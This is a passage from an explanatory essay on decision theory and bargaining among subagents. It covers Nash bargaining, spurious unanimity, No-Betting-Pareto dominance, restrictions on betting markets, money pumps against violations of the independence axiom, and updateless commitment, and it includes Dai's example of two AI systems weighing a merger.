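If a single part wants to play games, the Nash solution maximizes W^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3). If there is a separate gaming part in each world, with a fifteenth of the power, it maximizes W^(10/15) × (1 − p₁)^(1/15) × … × (1 − p₅)^(1/15). The table shows how much time goes to work in each case, and what happens if the person strikes a separate bargain in each world:

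| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Total good done | Average time for games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 40% |
| Five gaming parts | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 | 46% |
| A separate bargain in each world | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 33% |

To find the solution for five parts, Garrabrant uses the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. The numbers here are ten copies of W and the five terms 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂) and so on up to 50(1 − p₅). These fifteen numbers always add up to 150, and the Nash solution maximizes their product, so each must equal 10. This gives pᵢ = 1 − 1/i.

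Gaming has a third of the power in both cases, but splitting it into five parts increases its average time from 40% to 46% and reduces the world-saving part's units of good from 12 to 10. The gaming side therefore has a reason to present itself as five parts, and the world-saving part has a reason to insist that gaming is only one.

The last row of the table shows that it also matters which decisions the parts bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this as the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over all decisions at once allows more trades, but the parts must then anticipate every decision they may face and estimate how likely each one is.

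If every party has the same exponent, as in the unweighted version of Geometric UDT, splitting a subagent into identical copies gives it more influence. If the farmer plants nothing without a deal, counting her second subagent twice lowers the probability of planting the dry-weather crop from 81% to 50%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's confidence-based exponents prevent this. Two identical copies of a theory divide its exponent between them, and because x^a × x^b = x^(a + b), together they have as much influence as the original. This rule doesn't cancel the effect of the split in Garrabrant's example, because the five gaming parts want different things.

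Merging can also increase the total that two parties receive. Suppose three parties with equal power divide 90 chips, each worth $1 to the first party and $3 to the second. If they bargain separately, each gets 30 chips, so the first two receive $120 in total. If those two merge into one party that has their combined power and wants as much money as possible, it gets 60 chips and gives them all to the second member, for a total of $180. The first member gets nothing unless the second shares the money.

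Garrabrant sees the boundaries between parties as a choice about which interests an agent may sacrifice for others. Within a party, the agent adds up expected utilities, so one component can lose everything for the sake of the total. Between parties, it multiplies gains, which prevents this. If the whole agent is one party, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If the parties are too small, it may hardly maximize anything. Garrabrant thinks the right boundaries depend on context, and says he is happy for his own subagents to exploit each other in some places.

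### A zero point from Thompson sampling

Garrabrant has remarked that Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning by trial and error, provides a "semi-principled" zero point. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, then takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. This is also a Nash bargain in which each hypothesis's utility is the probability that the agent takes that hypothesis's best action, so zero utility means the agent never takes it. If two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have different best actions, the agent takes the first hypothesis's action with probability q = 0.7, because that value maximizes q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3. Demski mentions Thompson sampling as a possible fallback policy for Geometric UDT.

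A commenter showed the drawback with a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. Guessing the right combination is worth 10, guessing wrong is worth 1, and passing is worth 9. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, passing isn't the best action under any of them, so Thompson sampling always guesses and usually gets 1. If the agent instead has a single hypothesis in which the combination is random, it passes and gets 9.

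A Nash bargain over payoffs would result in passing even with a million separate hypotheses, because each does better with a certain 9 than with a one-in-a-million chance of 10. Thompson sampling gets its zero point by ignoring the value each hypothesis assigns to its second choice. It also requires the agent to decide what counts as a separate hypothesis.

### Side payments

Parties who can pay each other may reach better deals. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for one cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without a deal, they get nothing. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens, exchanges them for $1 billion and gives her half. Bob still gets $500 million, and Alice gets $500 million instead of 50 cents.

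Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, finds a similar effect in Nash's own example of barter. In the agreement with the largest product of gains, one trader gives up an item that the other values less than they do, so the sum of the gains is smaller than it could be. With money and fair prices, the traders can maximize the product and the sum at the same time.

Some would say Alice can't reasonably expect more than $1, the most she could get from the tokens herself. Others reply that Bob gets nothing without her consent, so they should share the proceeds equally. The answer again depends on the disagreement point. If each would keep 50 tokens without a deal, they would share only the roughly $500 million they gain by trading, and Alice would get about $250 million.

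In some games, the rules determine the parties' bargaining positions. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that several earlier solutions for two-player games, including one of Nash's, give the same result when the players can pay each other money. The paper splits each game into a cooperative part, where the players have the same payoffs, and a competitive part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players choose the actions with the largest total payoff and share it equally, then adjust the shares by the value of the competitive part. But hypotheses inside one agent usually have no moves of their own, so there is no such game to analyse.

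Subagents have no money, but they could trade influence weights. A subagent that cares a lot about today's decision could get its way by giving another subagent more weight in later decisions. The Critch–Russell rule already transfers weight between subagents, but those transfers depend on what the agent observes.

Letting subagents compensate each other with weight brings back the trade in influence that guaranteed shares were meant to prevent, because a subagent that can trade its weight can also bet it. Suppose Alice and Bob each have half of the weight. Alice is 90% sure that the next cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They agree that whoever is wrong will give the other 20 percentage points of weight. Each expects to gain 16 points on average. If they make the same bet twice and both cakes are green, Alice has 10% of the weight left.

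Banning bets on weight while allowing outright sales would not solve the problem, because Alice could sell Bob 20 points for a promise that she gets the whole next cake if it is red. If it is green, she gets nothing for them. A guaranteed share therefore has to include some influence that its owner can't sell. With a floor of 20%, Alice could trade away 30 of her 50 points but no more, even if she and Bob both wanted to continue.

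## Whether a bet both sides want is a real gain

Alice and Bob would each rather bet on the colour of the cake than split it evenly. The case for letting them bet rests on the Pareto principle, that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. But they disagree about the cake's colour, and they can't both be right. If the same probability q that the cake is red is used for both of them, the bet gives Alice an expected 30q and Bob an expected 30(1 − q). Their total is 30 whatever q is, compared with 40 under the even split.

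If Alice and Bob shared a probability q, they could not both want the bet, because Alice would prefer it only if q were above two thirds and Bob only if q were below one third. This difficulty doesn't depend on adding their utilities, so it remains even if a defender of the bet refuses to add them because expected utility theory doesn't put them on a common scale.

Each of them also thinks the bet is bad for the other. Alice expects Bob to get only 3 from it on average, and Bob expects the same for her.

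### Spurious unanimity

Philippe Mongin, who proved the impossibility theorem for groups with different beliefs, also criticized the Pareto principle directly. He called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign products and people to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't count their agreement as a reason to build it.

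Mongin argues that anyone who judges on a group's behalf needs a reason to rank one option above another. A bare preference is not a reason, so the judge has to rely on the members' reasons for their preferences. If those reasons conflict, the judge has no reason to favor the option the members all prefer. Mongin adds that the judge has no reason to favor the opposite either. His argument therefore removes the support that unanimity gave to Alice and Bob's bet, but it does not show that they should split the cake.

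The people in these examples can be rational. In Mongin's formal version, two expected-utility maximizers want opposite outcomes and disagree about which of two events is more likely. Alice and Bob's bet fits this case when we compare it with its reverse, which would give Bob a red cake and Alice a green one. Both prefer the original bet because each wants the cake, and Alice expects it to be red while Bob expects it to be green. In Savage's theory, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference in their probabilities produces infinitely many cases like this.

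One repair would be to count unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. This avoids the impossibility theorem, because the proof applies the Pareto principle to at least one spurious case. But Mongin found that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone who drew a white ball thinks that the other person probably drew a black one, and so that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people report that an odd number is more likely, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls and the number is even.

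If the two people hear each other's reports, they will reach the same conclusion as the observer and the problem disappears. Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs, so the problem does not affect them. It could affect subagents that receive different information and report only their conclusions.

### A test that separates bets from risk-sharing

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a less drastic change to the Pareto principle. It begins with two trades that look identical in the standard model of a market. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the reverse tastes, so they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance,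 so they bet their dollars on it. The trades differ because at least one of Ann and Bill is mistaken about oil, whereas nobody can be mistaken about preferring apples.

Their criterion has two conditions. One arrangement No-Betting-Pareto dominates another if:

- everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would still prefer it if they all believed it.

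The second condition requires only that it be possible for everyone to gain without anyone being wrong, so nobody has to hold the shared belief.

Ann and Bill's bet fails the second condition, as does Alice and Bob's. The following investment in a start-up meets it. Agnes has an idea that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She is 90% sure of success but unwilling to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who thinks the chance is only 30%, puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He stands to gain $5 million or lose $1 million, so he expects to gain $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would expect to do better than if the company were never started under any shared probability of success above one sixth.

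The criterion excludes every pure bet between people who start with fixed amounts and value each additional unit no more than the last. Under a shared belief, each of them would want the bet only if they expected to have more on average than they have now. They can't all expect this under the same belief, because a bet only moves existing resources between them.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties' utilities, the change increases the weighted sum in at least one state of the world. The cake bet fails this test because, with equal weights, it yields a total of 30 instead of 40 whether the cake is red or green. No shared belief could therefore justify the bet. This conclusion doesn't depend on measuring the parties' utilities on a common scale, because the test covers every way of weighting them.

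The criterion never supports an arrangement that the parties reject. If the robot is set to split the cake evenly, the criterion does not support switching to the bet. If the robot is already set to carry out the bet, the criterion does not support switching back, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. If each were only 60% sure of winning, both would want to switch from the bet to the even split, and the criterion would support this because a shared belief of 50% would justify it. The criterion therefore lets people trade away a risk but not create one, and whether Alice and Bob end up betting can depend on the robot's original setting.

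The test also depends on which states we include. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can invest them in a project. It will pay Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in one state, Bart 3 and Abigail nothing in a second, and each of them 4 in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second, so both want to invest. Both consider the third state impossible, but the project passes the test because a shared belief could give that state a high probability. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only averages of the beliefs people hold. One of their criteria compares weighted sums of utility under each of these averages. With equal weights for Alice and Bob, it ranks the even split above the bet.

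Gilboa and colleagues prefer to allow any shared belief because if some of the parties must be wrong, they may all be wrong. They also like that a regulator could apply their test without knowing what anyone believes. Two of the three economists, Gilboa and Samuelson, later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may be too narrow for people who do not assign a single probability to each event.

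### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

No-Betting-Pareto often leaves pairs of arrangements unranked, but an agent needs a complete ranking to act. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler derived one in 2004 from a narrower Pareto principle, which requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. If the group also maximizes expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted average of its members' utility functions, and its prior must be a weighted average of their priors.

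Suppose the robot gives Alice and Bob equal weights in both averages. Its prior for a red cake is then 50%. When it sees a red cake, it updates by Bayes' rule, which raises Alice's weight in the average of the priors from 0.5 to 0.9. Her weight in the average of the utility functions stays at 0.5. The robot therefore gives each of them half the cake, as it would if the cake were green.

Under the Critch–Russell rule, the agent judges what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs. Separate averaging gives the agent one prior for judging everyone's interests, and the parties reach that prior without betting. Under separate averaging, the agent satisfies the independence axiom and learns from evidence like any other expected-utility maximizer. A subagent that predicts badly loses influence over the agent's beliefs but keeps its influence over the agent's goals. This may appeal to people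 who object to giving Alice more cake for being good at guessing colours.

The drawback is that the agent no longer satisfies the full Pareto principle. Alice and Bob each expect 7 less than they would from the bet, and may refuse to hand over the robot on those terms. Whether this matters depends on whether their expectations of 27 should count, given that they can't both be right.

### How limits on trade can protect people who bet badly

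The loser of a single bet over a cake loses only the cake, but the stakes are higher when people can keep betting their future income. Economists call a market "complete" if people can buy and sell a claim on every possible event, and they usually regard completeness as an ideal. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) ask whether people who can keep betting their income would be better off if they could not trade so freely.

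The paper begins with its own case of spurious unanimity. In it, a population consists of N equal groups, each certain that a different state of the world will occur. A proposal will benefit only the group that turns out to be right and harm the rest. Everyone supports it, although everyone knows it will harm all the groups but one.

The main model has two traders who live forever. In each period after the first, one of them receives two thirds of a fixed total income and the other one third, with a 50% chance of each outcome. If both knew this, they would insure each other and consume the same amount in every period. Suppose instead that only the first trader knows the odds, and the second believes it has a 55% chance of receiving the smaller income. The second trader then buys too many claims that pay out when that happens. This trade is partly insurance and partly, in effect, a bet against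 the first trader.

The bets lose money on average. After 100 periods, the pessimist's average consumption has fallen from 0.493 to 0.432, and the average debt is about three years' income. In the long run, the pessimist's consumption tends to zero, but the pessimist blames the losses on bad luck and expects to become rich. Measured by the true odds, the welfare loss equals that of a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

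To compare market rules, Blume and colleagues calculate each trader's expected utility from the true probabilities instead of the trader's own. The regulator does not know those probabilities, or what anyone believes, so the paper considers a range for each and judges every rule by its worst case. In the main version, welfare means the welfare of whichever trader is worse off. The next table gives the improvement over unrestricted trade, expressed as an equivalent permanent increase in consumption, when each trader's belief can be anywhere from 45% to 55%:

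| Restriction | True probability is 50% | True probability is between 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can only save or borrow, with no claims on particular events | 6.4% | 22.1% |
| They can't owe more than two years' average income | 2.7% | 20.0% |
| They pay a tax that rises steeply with the size of a trade | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Under the first rule, the pessimist can no longer bet on having a low income and saves for it instead. This raises the pessimist's average consumption over 100 periods from 0.492 to 0.526. The tax only slows the loss of wealth, while a debt limit caps it. The best debt limit in the model is 36% of a year's average income. Traders who agreed about the odds would need to borrow 33% to insure each other, so this limit allows that insurance but leaves little room for bets.

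These results favour restrictions partly because the criterion is based only on worst cases, and the worst cases for unrestricted trade involve strong disagreement. If all beliefs were between 49% and 51% and the truth was 50%, unrestricted trade would do better than allowing only saving and borrowing. The model also assumes that restrictions don't change the total income to be shared, which Blume and colleagues regard as its most important limitation.

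A floor on subagents' influence weights resembles a debt limit. It lets subagents trade and insure each other but stops any of them from betting away the last of its influence. The analogy works only if losing influence deprives a subagent of something that it alone values, as the pessimist values its own consumption.

Protecting the loser can also hurt the winner. By the true odds, an even split of the cake is better than the bet for both Alice and Bob only if the chance of red is between one third and two thirds. If it is 90%, cancelling the bet costs Alice 7 and gains Bob 17. But Blume and colleagues prove, for markets like theirs, that when two people with different beliefs trade until neither can gain further by their own odds, the result is inefficient by any single set of odds. The cake bet is inefficient in the same way. At a 90% chance of red, it gives Alice an expected 27 and Bob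 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with 70% probability and split it evenly otherwise. Alice would still expect 27, but Bob would expect 6. However, someone would have to know the true odds to choose these percentages.

### Whose judgement counts

Alice can accept that one of them must be wrong and still think it is Bob. An observer who overrides them both may know less about the cake than either of them does. Blocking the bet may also achieve little, since they could make it privately.

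Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that someone might extend consumer sovereignty from tastes to beliefs, and so let people make such trades knowingly. They don't share this view, and they think the case for restrictions is especially strong when an institution bets with other people's money. A pension fund can't excuse a poor return by saying it sincerely believed in its investments.

A more radical reply is that probabilities are only part of a formula that describes people's choices. If so, Alice's odds are no more open to correction than her taste for cake, and the bet is as real a gain as a swap of fruit. Blume and colleagues concede that choices alone can't fully separate beliefs from tastes. Someone who stakes a lot on red may think red is likely, or may want cake more if red comes up. Gilboa and colleagues answer that we treat beliefs and tastes differently in practice, since we ask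 experts how likely something is but not what we ought to like. The radical reply has little force for subagents that stand for hypotheses, because they differ in what they claim about the world.

### Which subagents the criticism affects

The criticism does not apply to subagents that have the same utility function. If one of them prefers a policy under its own prior, all the others would also prefer it under that prior, so every policy they all want passes the No-Betting-Pareto test. The farmer's two subagents may bet influence on the weather, but neither has a harvest of its own to lose. For them, separate averaging also gives the same result as letting bets decide influence, because there is only one utility function to average.

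Mongin's stricter standard could still count some of their agreements as spurious. Suppose the farmer is considering a pond that would store water in a dry summer and prevent floods in a wet one, but waste money in a normal one. One subagent expects drought and the other expects floods, so they want the pond for different reasons. Yet any average of their priors also favours building it, so the farmer has a good reason to build despite their disagreement.

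When the subagents have different utility functions, whether the criticism applies depends on how much their interests conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each value the other's utility from cake at a fraction k of their own. By Alice's odds, the bet is worth 27 + 3k to her and the even split 20 + 20k. She prefers the bet only if k is below 7/17, or about 0.41, and the same is true of Bob. In that case they both want to bet, although no shared belief can justify it. If k is higher, neither wants to bet, because each expects the other to lose too much.

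Alice and Bob are separate people, so they can at least claim the right to take their own risks. The parts of one person have a weaker claim, because the whole person has to live with the result of their bets, just as the members of a pension fund live with the result of bets made on their behalf. Suppose the part of a woman that wants a demanding career expects the economy to boom, the part that wants a quiet life expects a slump, and they bet the next ten years of her life on it. Each part expects to win, but she knows in advance that one of the two things she wants will get none of those years.

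## Giving up expected utility, and whether a trader can profit from it

An agent whose parts bargain may prefer a coin toss to either of its possible results. Suppose the woman's two parts each value the life they want at 1 and the other life at 0, and each gets 0 without a deal. Under the Nash solution with equal exponents, either life for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair toss between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An expected-utility maximizer never has this preference, because it values a fair toss at the average of the two results' values, which can't be higher than both.

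The preference violates the independence axiom. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalizes a well-known example in which a parent has one gift and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Mixing each of the two equally ranked options, half and half, with "the second child gets it" turns one into a fair toss, while the other still gives the gift to the second child for certain. The axiom requires the parent to rank these equally too, but the parent prefers the toss. The paper shows that even very weak requirements of fairness before the toss are inconsistent with the axiom.

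A Nash bargainer can still satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are completeness, transitivity and continuity. As long as the disagreement point stays fixed and no party falls below it, the Nash product gives every lottery a single score. These scores rank all lotteries without cycles, and they change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. Kelly betting also satisfies independence, because a Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

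### Two AI systems consider merging

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if, for example, they fight a destructive war or split the universe equally.

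The paperclip system and the staple system could hand everything over to a new system that maximizes the sum of their utilities. Suppose this new system would have a 90% chance of making enough paperclips if it tried, or an 85% chance of making enough staples. It would always make paperclips, and the staple system can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. The Nash solution, with a disagreement point of zero, is to choose the goal by a fair coin toss, which gives the paperclip system a 45% chance of success and the staple system 42.5%. Dai concluded that two rational systems might agree to merge only into one that is irrational by the usual standard, and that the standard needs expanding.

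One reply is that the systems can toss the coin before they merge. They put their resources in trust, toss a coin that both consider fair, and then build a system that maximizes the winner's utility function. The new system satisfies every axiom, and only the founding agreement involves a preference for a lottery. This works if the loser can't take its resources back after the toss, since it would have a strong incentive to do so.

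Dai says that each system would need a chance of success close to 50%, which fits two systems of equal strength. If war would give the paperclip system a 50% chance of success and the staple system 20%, those figures become the disagreement point. If the merged system were then sure to achieve whichever goal it pursued, the Nash solution would split the remaining 30% equally, so the systems would need a biased coin that gave paperclips a 65% chance and staples 35%.

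Dai's other example involves beliefs. Two AI systems find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merged into a system with the average of their priors, that system would give each combination a 45% chance. Trying one would then be worth only 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged system would try neither. Knowing this, the two refuse to merge.

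They can refuse without giving up expected utility. The proposed merger fails because it averages their beliefs separately from their utilities. Suppose they merge under the Critch–Russell rule instead, and each cares only about what its own dollar brings in. Whatever the weights, trying both guesses then scores 2.7 and trying neither scores 2, so the merged system tries both and still maximizes expected utility.

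### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's main argument against the independence axiom concerns a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who must decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of getting the job and will find out next week.

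The following figures fit the story. Each of them gets 0 without an agreement.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| California | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.3696 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. If they had an 80% chance of California, they would prefer Atlanta as the fallback. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

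The reversal happens because the Nash product depends on proportional changes. Without California, moving to Atlanta instead of Boston raises Alice's utility by 50% and lowers Bob's by 50%. When Bob is likely to get the job, making the same change to the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers his by less than 5%. Garrabrant describes this as fairness, because Bob does very well in most of the worlds they might end up in, so Alice should get her way in the others.

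If they have to name one fallback city, they switch from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of California passes 25%. If they can also toss a coin to choose it, they give Atlanta some probability whenever there is any chance of California, and they choose Atlanta with certainty once that chance reaches 40%.

The influence weights behind these choices depend on the available options, as the Nash planner's do. Alice and Bob have equal weights when the couple chooses Boston, but when they plan for California, Alice's weight is about 0.66 and Bob's is about 0.34.

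### Selling the couple the same plan twice

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make one by one, but that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

Suppose the couple plans to move to Boston if Bob doesn't get the job. A trader offers to change the fallback to Atlanta for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.01. They pay, because the Nash product is then 0.43 × 0.83 = 0.357, compared with 0.352 if they keep Boston as the fallback.

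If Bob then fails to get the job, the trader offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for the same fee. They can't recover the first fee, so they compare 0.12 for Atlanta with 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152 for Boston. They pay again and move to Boston, each 0.02 worse off than if they had ignored the trader. If Bob gets the job, they move to California, each 0.01 worse off, so the trader profits in both cases.

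The couple agreed about every probability, so this pump doesn't need conflicting beliefs. It is a consequence of Myerson's timing effect.

### The same pump with the cake

When parties disagree about the facts, a trader can exploit their bet. Suppose the robot is set to halve the cake for the original Alice and Bob, who are each 90% sure of opposite colours. A trader offers to switch them to the bet in return for 1 unit of utility from each. They accept because the product of their expected utilities rises from 20 × 20 = 400 to 26 × 26 = 676, even after the trader's share.

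Suppose the cake turns out to be red, and Alice and Bob bargain again with a disagreement point of zero. Keeping the bet scores 30 × 0 = 0, while paying another unit each to halve the cake scores 19 × 19 = 361, so they pay to undo the bet. They do the same if the cake is green. Either way, each ends up with half a cake and two fees to pay, which is worth 18 instead of 20. A greedy trader could charge each of them almost 7 for the first change and almost 20 for the second, which adds up to more than the value of half a cake.

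A group that adds its members' expected utilities with fixed equal weights is open to the same money pump as one that uses Nash's formula. It would pay to enter the bet, because the total rises from 40 to 54. After seeing the cake, it would pay to leave, because the bet now yields a total of 30 and the even split yields 40. The Critch–Russell rule prevents this by raising the winner's weight, so that the group keeps to the bet.

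A trader can also profit from subagents that share a goal. The farmer who divides her field between two crops follows the forecast more closely if her subagents bargain before it arrives than if they bargain afterwards. Both subagents would pay a little before the forecast to adopt the early plan, and would then jointly pay a little after it to return to the late one.

Both pumps depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. With a disagreement point of zero, they lose everything unless they renew the plan. If the current plan stands until both agree to change it, neither pump works. In the couple's case, Bob refuses to make Atlanta the fallback, because his expected utility would fall from 0.88 to 0.84. In the cake case, both accept the bet, and then the winner refuses to undo it.

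This protection holds whenever each party updates by Bayes' rule. Each party accepts only trades that it currently believes will improve its own prospects, so it can't have expected at the start that the whole series would hurt it. Wentworth's committees of veto-holders were safe for the same reason. But vetoes can have serious drawbacks, as they did in the hard-choices example.

### The updateless reply

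Garrabrant denies that the trader can exploit the couple. When Bob doesn't get the job and the trader offers Boston, the couple declines because they are happy with Atlanta. Bob does well in the worlds where they move to California, so he can accept a loss in this one. The couple is updateless, meaning that even after learning that California is impossible, they still take account of the worlds where it was possible.

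Garrabrant extends this to plans the couple never made. Suppose they accept the job without discussing a fallback, and the job's funding disappears overnight. They can still ask what fallback they would have agreed to beforehand, and move to Atlanta.

The reply fits a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay in favour of dropping the axiom, explains that Hammond derived it from two assumptions about choices made in stages. The first is dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start, and the second is consequentialism, which here means that the agent considers only what is still possible when it chooses. The couple that pays the trader twice violates only dynamic consistency, while Garrabrant's couple violates only consequentialism. Neither has to satisfy the axiom, but only the couple that pays the trader twice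 loses money.

In a comment that the essay discusses, Garrabrant went further and called the concept of expected utility maximization a mistake. He said that every argument he knows for it assumes that an agent stops caring about other possible worlds once it has observed which world it is in.

Philosophers call an agent that sticks to its original plan "resolute". *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. Elliott Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, raised a dilemma that he credits to Gustafsson. When carrying out its plan, a resolute agent either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them, which doesn't defend its original preferences. The essay's reply is that the agent's preferences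 were always about the whole plan, so they neither change nor conflict with what it does.

The couple's figures show what they give up by taking the second option. If they fix their weights at the first bargain, with 0.66 for Alice and 0.34 for Bob, they score Atlanta at about 0.46, Boston at 0.40 and California at 0.61. They then maximize expected utility with those weights, and would choose Atlanta over Boston even if California had never come up. An observer who met them afterwards would find no violation of independence, and the only trace of bargaining would be the weights, which came from maximizing the product of their gains.

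Committing to the cake bet has a larger downside. The robot resists the trader by giving Alice the whole cake and Bob nothing. Refusing to reopen the bargain protects the robot from the trader, but it also prevents a subagent that predicted badly from recovering its share. The same is true of Geometric UDT, whose hypotheses bargain only once, before any evidence arrives.

Garrabrant's reply also conflicts with his own treatment of video games. There, he argued that someone who wants to play in this world gets no compensation from a counterpart who plays more in another. Bob could say the same about living in Boston. Suppose we split him into a Bob who gets the job and a Bob who doesn't, with 80% and 20% of his bargaining power. The product then becomes

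(Alice's expected utility)^0.5 × (utility of Bob with the job)^0.4 × (utility of Bob without it)^0.1.

This is about 0.565 if the fallback is Atlanta and 0.577 if it is Boston, so the couple keeps Boston. The second Bob has only a tenth of the total power, but he would lose half his utility in Atlanta.

If we split Alice in the same way, the couple maximizes the expected value of log(Alice's utility) + log(Bob's utility). This is an expected utility, so the couple satisfies independence again. It makes the same choice before and after hearing about the job, so the trader has nothing to sell.

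### Sure losses and forgone gains

The trader inflicts a sure loss on the couple, since they end up with less than they could have had, whatever happens. A group can also forgo a gain by turning down a plan that every member expects to be better. Both leave the members worse off by some standard, but a group that never trades can avoid every sure loss and still forgo many gains.

The table shows how different groups respond when the robot is set to halve the cake and the trader charges each person 1 unit per change. The last two columns compare their results with the 20 each person would get by ignoring the trader.

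| Type of group | Response to the trader | Alice and Bob get, if the cake is red | Sure loss | Expected gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to its first bargain | Enters the bet and keeps it | 29 and −1 | None | None |
| Bargains again, without foresight | Enters the bet and undoes it | 18 and 18 | 2 each | 6 each |
| Bargains again, with foresight | Refuses to enter the bet | 20 and 20 | None | 6 each |
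| Never bets | Refuses to enter the bet | 20 and 20 | None | 6 each |

The group with foresight expects to undo the bet, so it won't pay to enter it. This is called "sophisticated" choice, and it stops the trader from charging the group to enter the bet and again to undo it. But Thornley points out that, on the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump whenever it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Suppose Alice and Bob already have the bet and foresee that they will cancel it at no charge once they see the cake. If the trader offers to make the bet irrevocable for 1 unit each, they accept, because 26 × 26 is more than 20 × 20. They have then paid to keep a bet that a committed group would have kept for free.

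A group that averages its members' beliefs and utilities separately never bets. With equal weights, it scores the even split at 20 and the bet at 15, both before and after seeing the cake, so it has no reason to pay for either change.

How much a forgone gain matters depends on whether the gain was real. Anyone who considers Alice and Bob's agreement to bet spurious, as Mongin would, won't mind that they missed the bet. The farmer's loss is harder to dismiss, because late bargaining lowers her average harvest whichever subagent is right, even if she never meets a trader.

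### Can a fuller description of the outcomes save the axiom?

Some defenders of expected utility think the couple never violated independence, because "Atlanta after missing out on California" may be a different outcome from "Atlanta". If the couple assigns them different utilities, it can prefer Boston in general and Atlanta after losing the job, and still maximize expected utility. Thornley makes a similar point about someone who passes up a sure million and is especially disappointed to win nothing. Winning nothing with that disappointment is a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

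In the couple's case, the description of the outcome has to include how likely the job once was, as well as the bad news about it. They want Atlanta as the fallback if the chance of California was 80%, but Boston if it was 10% and they have to name one city, even though in both cases they missed out on California and moved somewhere else. Living in Atlanta is then worth more to them because of a probability that no longer affects their lives.

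*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this makes the axiom impossible to violate. If we can add any feature of a choice to its outcomes, every pattern of behaviour satisfies independence, and the axiom can't show that any of them is irrational. This objection is fair if redescription has no limits, but some redescriptions do rule out some behaviour. A couple that really values "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California" more than Boston will not pay to switch back, so this description fits the committed couple and not the one that pays the trader twice.

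The Critch–Russell construction for subagents with different beliefs already uses a limited version of this idea. It expands the description of an outcome to include which subagent's model is true, but not past probabilities.

### Would compensation be better?

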